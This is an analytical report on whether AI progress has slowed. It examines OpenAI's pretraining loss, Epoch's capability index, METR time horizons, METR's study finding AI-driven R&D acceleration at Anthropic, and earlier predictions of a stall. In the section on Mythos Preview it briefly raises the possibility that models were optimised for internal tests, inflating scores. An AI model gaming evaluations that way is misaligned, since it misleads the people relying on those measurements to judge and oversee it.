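Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4o runs from 124.2 to 130.7, or from 4.6 points below its score to 1.9 above. If AECI is similarly precise, the 2.9-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 Sonnet could be noise, but the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is far too large to be noise. Configuration is also less of a problem when comparing GPT-4o with o3, because Anthropic tested the public versions of both OpenAI models.

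In 2026, the mismatch reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss was falling much faster but that capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), had not sped up as much. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and AECI rose by 27.4 points. AECI had risen by almost as much from GPT-4o to o3, when loss hardly changed, so a given fall in loss does not correspond to a consistent rise in AECI.

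Pachocki expects each small reduction in loss to matter more as models improve. His main example is mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. The models began to produce groundbreaking results once the company switched to one with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but points out that it doesn't show the lower loss caused the results. OpenAI was improving many things at once, including RL, so nearly any measure of progress would have changed at about the same time.

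### How reliable are the measurements?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of how the company measured loss. thezvi, who reports this concern, considers it possible but doubts it is right.

One known problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it rises when each token covers more text and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 0.05, even though the published figures differ by less than 0.01.

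Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real percentage for this code, or whether the company corrected for the change. Suleyman suggests that companies instead report bits per byte, which is the total error divided by the length of the text and so does not depend on the tokenizer.

The tokenizer change could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, it cannot explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 or why it fell in 2026.

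The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the measured loss could differ considerably from the model's true average on all of OpenAI's code. However, every model predicts the same snapshot, so if it contains unusually difficult code, all their losses go up. Differences between models are therefore more reliable than the individual values. The differences of 0.002 between some models could still be noise, but the fall of more than 0.1 in 2026 is much harder to explain as noise.

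A bigger concern is that the test covers only code from one company. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this test would fall more than their loss on ordinary text. OpenAI has not published a comparable series for other kinds of text. Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, on different data, which suggests that pretraining did improve. But Anthropic's curve bends much less, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's sharp bend would appear on other data.

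Some choices in training can raise a model's loss without making the finished product worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining and adding training objectives besides predicting the next token. He worried that companies would distort the measure if it became a limit. But developers also change these things for ordinary reasons, so two base models with the same loss may not be equally good starting points for RL.

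PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score, which is calculated from loss, does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can be very good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

Nobody knows the floor, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's recent gains are large or small compared with what is left. The table shows how much of the remaining reducible loss each step removed under three assumed floors. All three floors are below 0.68 because Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70.

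| Step | Floor of 0 | Floor of 0.5 | Floor of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 13% | 31% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model | 4% | 11% | 26% |

With a floor of zero, which is unrealistic, the latest step removed about half as large a share as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. With a floor of 0.65, it removed a slightly larger share. Whether the latest step shows diminishing returns therefore depends on the floor, which nobody has measured. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra removed the largest share under all three assumptions, so the conclusion that pretraining improved a great deal in 2026 does not depend on the floor.

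### What the losses would have suggested in 2025

An outsider who saw only OpenAI's losses in mid-2025 would naturally have concluded that pretraining had stalled. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and o3, two years newer, had a loss of 0.902. The lowest loss, 0.876, belonged to GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI was already withdrawing from its API.

That would have been a fair description of OpenAI's pretraining over those two years, but it would have been wrong about AI progress even then, because o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI with almost the same loss.

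It would also have led to a poor forecast. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the lowest loss fell by about 0.017 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have reached a loss of 0.761 in about 2031. It reached that loss in November 2026, and its internal model was already at 0.732.

Some observers more usefully asked why pretraining had slowed. In October 2025, Transformer argued that scaling had paused because companies needed time to build data centres and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Neither reason implied a limit to what pretraining could achieve, and both could stop applying within a year or two. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, likewise said that pretraining was not dead.

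Forecasts based on the 2026 figures carry a similar risk. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from GPT-6.2 Astra's level, its released models would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 between about April and June 2027. That forecast relies on a nine-month trend across a handful of models, although the flat trend that misled observers in 2025 had lasted more than two years.

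## Has capability improved more slowly with each generation?

The main public measures show no slowdown. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. The length of tasks that models can complete now doubles in about half the time it used to. Gains from one whole-number version to the next have not clearly shrunk either. Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much less is known about how fast models are improving at messier work.

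### The yearly gain has roughly doubled

ECI is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the trend, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new high. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

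The 90% intervals for the two rates, 6 to 11 and 13 to 18, do not overlap. The date of the change is much less certain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually instead of all at once.

Top scores on this index barely rose for about a year of the slower period. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3. Anyone judging progress at that point by the latest year alone would have seen a stall, just as the faster period was beginning.

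In a separate comparison using data from September 2026, Epoch AI split the record-setting models by type instead of by date. Scores rose 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and 6 points a year across the 10 others, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the other line, so the new method brought an immediate increase in scores as well as faster growth.

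The reasoning models' scores lie close to a straight line, so the public frontier advanced at a fairly steady pace between September 2024 and June 2026. Claude Fable 5 then held the record, at 162.5, for at least nine weeks. By 13 August the trend line was two points above that record, at 164.5. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the record o1 set in December 2024 lasted 15 weeks.

### Time horizons double about every 3.6 months

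METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. For each model, it then fitted an S-shaped curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

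METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, although it noted that progress might have sped up recently. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated from the revised results that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

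*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure, a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and reports that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. The forum post had expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending, but growth had not slowed by November 2026.

Both measures therefore show a speed-up around 2024 followed by steady growth at the faster rate. Epoch AI ran the same two-line analysis on METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, smaller and later than the one in ECI.

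The trend is much more reliable than the time horizon of any one model. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) gave METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace, so Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from half a year behind the trend to half a year ahead of it.

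Part of the problem was a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of 2025 contained only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but none of those that took two to four hours. The fitted curve balanced these results and gave a horizon of 59 minutes. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, other reasonable curves give substantially different horizons, although METR's choice predicts held-out results at least as well as the alternatives. A different curve would shift many models' horizons in the same direction, so it would change the trend less than the individual values.

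### Gains per release and per unit of compute

Capability can improve faster per year even as each release adds less capability than the one before. The table below uses the record-setting models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Its rates come from the first and last model in each row, so they differ slightly from Epoch AI's fitted rates.

| Record-setting models | Average gain | Average wait | Points per year |
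|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (non-reasoning) | 1.3 points | 80 days | 5.8 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro | 2.3 points | 65 days | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 2.0 points | 41 days | 18.2 |

The average gain is smaller in the last row than in the row above (2.0 against 2.3), but the yearly rate is higher because records came more often. Someone who looked only at the gain per launch could therefore report diminishing returns during the fastest progress in the table. The evidence for that claim would be weak, because the difference between the two averages is well within the uncertainty of the scores. The last two yearly rates also depend on where the rows are divided. If the split came one record later, at Gemini 3 Pro, they would be 13.9 and 16.9.

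Whole-number versions give a longer interval and a larger gain to measure:

| Step | Gain in ECI | Time between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 7.0 | 8 months | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 16.5 | 15 months | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 | 19.5 | 13 months | 19 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to 2.0 Pro | 18.7 | 14 months | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro to 3 Pro | 17.4 | 9 months | 22 |
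| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 29 months | 10 |

Claude's gains grew with each version, while Gemini's second gain was slightly smaller than its first but took five months less. Claude's last gain is overstated because it compares Opus with Fable, a larger class of model. For OpenAI, the closest available starting point before GPT-4 is InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 104.6 in the extended dataset. The gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4 was 21 points, similar to the 24 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, InstructGPT's score could be off by more than 20 points, so it is unclear which gain was larger.

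Returns to compute can be estimated by setting METR's early time horizons beside the training compute that Epoch AI lists for the same models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 hours |

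Returns to compute rose from one generation to the next, as measured by how many times the horizon doubled for each tenfold increase in compute. It doubled 2.8 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 9.4 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5's compute is uncertain, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but even the top of the range gives 4.8 doublings per tenfold increase.

Better methods explain most of that rise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and had a horizon of 42 minutes, about eight times as long as GPT-4's. Grok 4 used more than seven times GPT-5's estimated compute and had a shorter horizon, though the intervals for the two horizons overlap heavily.

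Returns do appear to diminish when the method is held roughly constant. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on similar amounts of text, so their training compute rises roughly in line with their parameter counts. Going from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion added about 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion added about 5. This is only one model family, the one whose results Ho and colleagues distrusted, and the smallest model's score is uncertain by several points. Still, one would expect a decline like this from a scaling law.

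### How Mythos Preview changed the picture

Whether progress appears to have slowed can depend heavily on one model. *Over eight months of progress in two* compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the trend on Anthropic's AECI, a line through eight earlier data points that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was only 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead.

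The size of the apparent speed-up depends on how the Mythos Preview data point is used. Comparing it only with the previous model gives more than eight months of progress in two months, at least a fourfold acceleration, but refitting the trend line to all the points gives almost no acceleration. If the eight earlier points were a quarter of a year apart and Mythos Preview came a quarter later, adding it would raise the slope from 13.6 to about 15.1 points a year, an 11% increase.

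Opus 4.7 suggests that Mythos Preview's larger size explains part of the jump. It is not evidence against the jump, because a smaller model can be on trend while a larger one advances the frontier. *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that if Anthropic had moved ahead of its usual growth in compute, later models might return to a slower pace, though perhaps still a faster one than before. Anthropic may also have optimised its models more for its internal tests, which would inflate the AECI scores.

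The models that followed are some evidence against a one-off jump. AECI rose from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, or about 23 points a year. That rate excludes the jump itself and is still well above the earlier 13.6 points a year, though it is based on two releases from one company over five months.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR examined the same question much more closely. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff.

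AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to extracts published by thezvi.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still account for much of Anthropic's progress, but its growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate as around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would still be improving about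 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

Staff gave much larger estimates of their own productivity in informal Slack polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

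The 1.9 figure could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the earlier rate was 20% below normal, for example, the acceleration relative to normal would be about 1.5. AECI also concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the effect of Anthropic automating more of its research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

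Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other developers go faster, though he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

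There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. METR's staff also had not expected the result, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside METR, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

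### What unreleased models add

Anthropic's estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi thinks these unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single step up and the rate was otherwise unchanged. He writes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

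The best public models are behind the best internal ones. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is a six-month lead at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

But a lead does not by itself mean that progress has accelerated. If Anthropic had always been six months ahead of its public models, adding every internal model would move the whole line up without changing its slope. Adding only recent internal models would make the slope steeper even if progress had not sped up. METR identified one unreleased model from 2022, but a fair comparison needs internal models from throughout the period, all dated in the same way. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small enough that the case for acceleration does not depend on it.

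### Google DeepMind's index rose steadily

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had kept rising at a constant rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI had not noticeably accelerated the company's progress, even though it wrote most of the production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

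In an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, nonetheless called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because if other sources of progress are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep the rate of progress constant. He may also have been describing newer models than those in the October report.

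It is also possible that Anthropic sped up and Google did not. The companies use different indexes, so their results cannot be compared directly, and each company chose what to disclose. A doubling at one developer is therefore poor evidence that the industry has doubled its pace, though neither company reported a slowdown.

### Objections to the scales

ECI avoids the ceiling on benchmark scores only as long as people keep writing harder tests. At the top of the scale, fewer tests separate the models, so the scores are less certain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate. A saturated benchmark makes a model look weaker than it is, so a lack of harder tests would tend to hide an acceleration, and could much more easily make progress appear to stall than to speed up.

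A more basic problem is that index points have no natural unit. Suppose the best model scores 120 one year, 128 the next and 143 the year after. The second gain is almost twice as large in points, but it is almost twice as large in ability only if a point represents the same amount of ability across the scale. Stretching the lower part of the scale would remove the acceleration without changing the order of the models. In ECI's statistical model, a given gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a particular benchmark by the same amount wherever it occurs. But the data cannot show whether multiplying the odds by the same amount always represents the same gain in ability, so treating those gains as equal is a choice.

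Time horizons avoid part of this problem because people understand hours of skilled work. But the shape of the trend still depends on the choice of scale, since steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a curve that keeps getting steeper on an ordinary one. Money is another natural unit. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so part of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total.

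ECI and time horizons sped up at about the same time, but they are not independent evidence of faster progress, because both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Developers also use such tasks for RL. If RL improved models mainly on the kinds of task in the tests, both measures would rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found some support for this concern. Three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, did not. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

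Critics have also long objected, as in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found much shorter horizons than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

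This is the best evidence that progress on tests overstates progress at work, but it covers only four months. People also choose which jobs to give a model, and if they choose harder and vaguer ones as models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability. METR's fixed set of tasks does not have this problem, though its tasks are tidier. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures.

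METR has begun to test messier work directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of benchmark results, welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the outcome.

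These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not that they are improving at it more slowly. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. A count of useful evaluations would miss much of that improvement, because the count stays at zero until a model produces an evaluation that a researcher wants to use.

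## How have earlier verdicts of a stall held up?

Since 2022, critics and reporters have repeatedly concluded that AI progress was slowing. Some claimed that models had more or less stopped improving, but later models contradicted this within about a year. Others claimed only that scaling up pretraining would bring smaller gains than before, a claim that fits much of the record from 2023 to 2025 but not 2026. The best-known verdicts and the replies to them often mixed the two claims.

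### Marcus in 2022

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made this case the longest. He wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that deep learning, the method behind language models, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling began to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy.

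OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and Marcus has since called it vastly better than GPT-3. His essay was therefore a poor guide to how fast capability would improve. But he had hedged, and several of his measures concerned reliability, where his criticisms stayed true for much longer.

Those complaints are hard to turn into a test of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting full access to GPT-4. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, declined because he also expected them to succeed. A model can improve greatly and still make many mistakes, so finding mistakes is weak evidence of how fast models are improving.

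Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. That is a different claim from "diminishing returns", which is about the rate of progress, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

### A flat year after GPT-4

In April 2024, Marcus made a firmer claim in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* and plotted data to support it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but had hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Marcus acknowledged that a model scoring 85% has little room to improve, so he also checked Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which models were still far from perfect, and found a similar pattern. He added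 that five to seven models had caught up with GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead.

Marcus's verdict of a stall described the previous year well, as the top ECI score had barely risen. But it was a very poor guide to the next year, because progress on that index sped up at about the time he was writing.

In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues reported in the SemiAnalysis article *Scaling Laws* that o1 had scored 78% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. People with PhDs scored about 70%. GPT-4 had scored 39% the year before, even with a search tool.

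Narayanan and Kapoor were more careful in AI Snake Oil in mid-2024. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI, but thought developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. Almost any outcome would fit that range, so their forecast is harder to check than their reasons.

One reason was a shortage of text. They estimated that transcribing all of YouTube would yield far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for Llama 3, and doubted that developers could increase the volume with synthetic data. The K2-Horizon team has since used synthetic data this way on a large scale, though its models are well short of the frontier.

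Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason was that customers wanted cheaper models, which gave companies little incentive to build bigger ones. This fits OpenAI's choice of a smaller model for GPT-5, but it fits less well with Anthropic's decision to build Mythos, which was larger than any Opus model, in 2026. They also expected training compute to keep growing even as models shrank, so they were not predicting an end to investment in training.

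### The reports of November 2024

The next verdict came from inside the companies. The Information reported that improvement in the basic models behind ChatGPT and similar products appeared to be slowing. Bloomberg followed with a longer account, which NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*.

Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's Orion had missed the company's targets and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training, partly because OpenAI had too little coding data. Three people said that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter summary of the reports, adds that Google had used more data and processing power for the model. One person said that Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than it should have, given its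 size and cost.

These were three large models from three companies, which is better evidence than one disappointing release. But readers had no scores, training compute or loss for any of them, so they couldn't tell whether the models had done worse than the scaling law predicted or only worse than their makers had hoped. OpenAI was also still post-training Orion.

Ilya Sutskever's comments carried particular weight because he had been one of the main advocates of scaling at OpenAI, which he co-founded and later left to start Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). He described the 2010s as "the age of scaling" and said that everyone was now looking for the next thing. He had been more optimistic while still at OpenAI, saying that there was plenty of data left to train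 on, according to Understanding AI.

Sutskever said that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. He did not say that AI had stopped improving or that scale no longer mattered. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew the same distinction in The Obsolete Newsletter, writing that returns to larger pretraining runs seemed to be flattening, which was different from deep learning as a whole stalling. Lovely also pointed out that Sutskever's company had much less money than its rivals, which gave it an interest in persuading people that size was no longer decisive.

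OpenAI's figures now support the narrow claim for that period, since they show almost the same pretraining loss for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The broader claim held up much less well. In early November 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" (quoted by Marcus in Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI had already previewed o1, which was far more capable than GPT-4o. Lovely expected capabilities to keep improving, but more slowly than over the previous dozen years. Measured by ECI, which goes back only to 2021, they improved faster instead.

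### The reception of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Two former employees said that the company had intended it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the expected leap in every area (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*).

GPT-4.5's results were mixed. It clearly beat GPT-4o on general knowledge but was only slightly better at solving problems across languages. Many early users found it worse than o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 at mathematics, coding and logic. But it beat o3-mini on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a test of software engineering, for which *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists 32.6% for GPT-4.5, 23.3% for GPT-4o and 10.8% for o3-mini. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o.

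Two weeks before GPT-4.5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be the company's last model without built-in reasoning. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (2025), Marcus claimed that this proved him right about pure scaling, meaning adding more data and parameters. After the launch, he wrote in *Hot take* that GPT-4.5 was "mostly a nothing burger" and that he had been right that pure scaling would hit a wall, or at least reach massively diminishing returns.

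Marcus's claim about pure scaling held up for about a year, as no OpenAI model released in the twelve months after GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss. Then the loss fell steeply. The drop rules out a lasting stall in pretraining, but it does not fully refute his claim, because OpenAI credits new research as well as more compute. Testing pure scaling would require two models that differ only in size, data and compute, and OpenAI has published no such comparison at the frontier.

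### The reception of GPT-5

The strongest claims came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Altman had posted an image from a Star Wars film before the launch, and at the event he compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Expectations then fell. Marcus reports in *GPT-5* that in an hour, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket cut their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month from 75% to 14%.

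Thousands of people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. The petition was evidence of a botched launch, but not of a stall, because users can prefer an older model's manner even when the newer model is more capable.

Most reviewers thought GPT-5 was a modest improvement. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) called it impressive but more of an incremental update than a breakthrough. Marcus called it "just the latest incremental advance", barely better than xAI's Grok 4 from the month before and worse on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Wilkins went much further in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, writing in a subheading that progress was "slowing down to a crawl".

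The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the most detailed version of the argument in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, an article for The New Yorker. He argued that scaling had faltered with Orion and that companies had turned to post-training instead. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. GPT-5 was better at programming, but he thought such gains were narrow. He cited Apple research in which reasoning models' performance fell to zero once puzzles became moderately complex. He wrote that if the sceptics were right, AI tools would improve steadily but gradually over the next few years. In the blog version, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he asked whether current AI was about as good as it would be for a while.

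Within a few months, some users saw a clear improvement. In January 2026, Willison described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as an inflection point for coding, because small gains had suddenly made many harder problems solvable. In the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the top ECI score rose nearly twice as fast as it had before April 2024.

Newport was largely right about how companies had changed their methods, but he wrongly inferred that post-training existing models would bring much smaller gains than building new ones. His concern that the gains would be narrow has more support, since they did come first in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But OpenAI's models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which would be surprising if post-training could only refine what earlier models already did.

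Marcus made a more limited claim than Newport or Wilkins. He accepted that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative improvement and defined a wall as "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". He listed chess, visual understanding and invented facts among the remaining problems. Rising capability scores can't refute his claim, because it concerns particular kinds of failure. Marcus also admitted that he was wrong to predict that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

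By 2026, the most prominent verdicts were about acceleration. The closest claim to a stall was Naam's argument that models were improving at real work much more slowly than test results implied. That argument rests on only four months of recent data, and too little time has passed to check it against later results.

### The verdicts compared

The table counts from the last model that the sceptics generally accepted as a clear leap, which was GPT-3 for the first verdict and GPT-4 for the others.

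| Verdict | Claim | Main evidence | Since the last clear leap | What followed within about a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may be nearing diminishing returns | Larger models faltering on truthfulness and reasoning | 21 months; several larger research models, no new whole-number GPT | GPT-4 |
| Marcus, April 2024 | Signs of diminishing returns | MMLU, Connections, rivals level with GPT-4 | 13 months; GPT-4 Turbo and five to seven rivals | o1 and o3; o3 scored 22 AECI points above GPT-4o |
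| Narayanan and Kapoor, mid-2024 | Scaling may be over, and alone will not reach AGI | Limited data, demand for cheaper models | 15 months; the same models plus GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A larger model, GPT-4.5, but bigger gains from reasoning |
| Press reports and Sutskever, November 2024 | Larger pretraining runs are bringing less | Unnamed insiders, Sutskever's own judgement | 20 months; three large unreleased models and a preview of o1 | OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat, apart from GPT-4.5; capability rose quickly |
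| Marcus, February 2025 | Pure scaling has hit a wall | GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | 23 months; those two large models, plus reasoning models | No lower loss at OpenAI for a year, then a steep fall |
| Newport and Wilkins, August 2025 | Progress has stalled or slowed to a crawl | GPT-5's reception, narrow gains | 29 months; one whole-number GPT, plus GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 | A rise of 12.5 ECI points in ten months |

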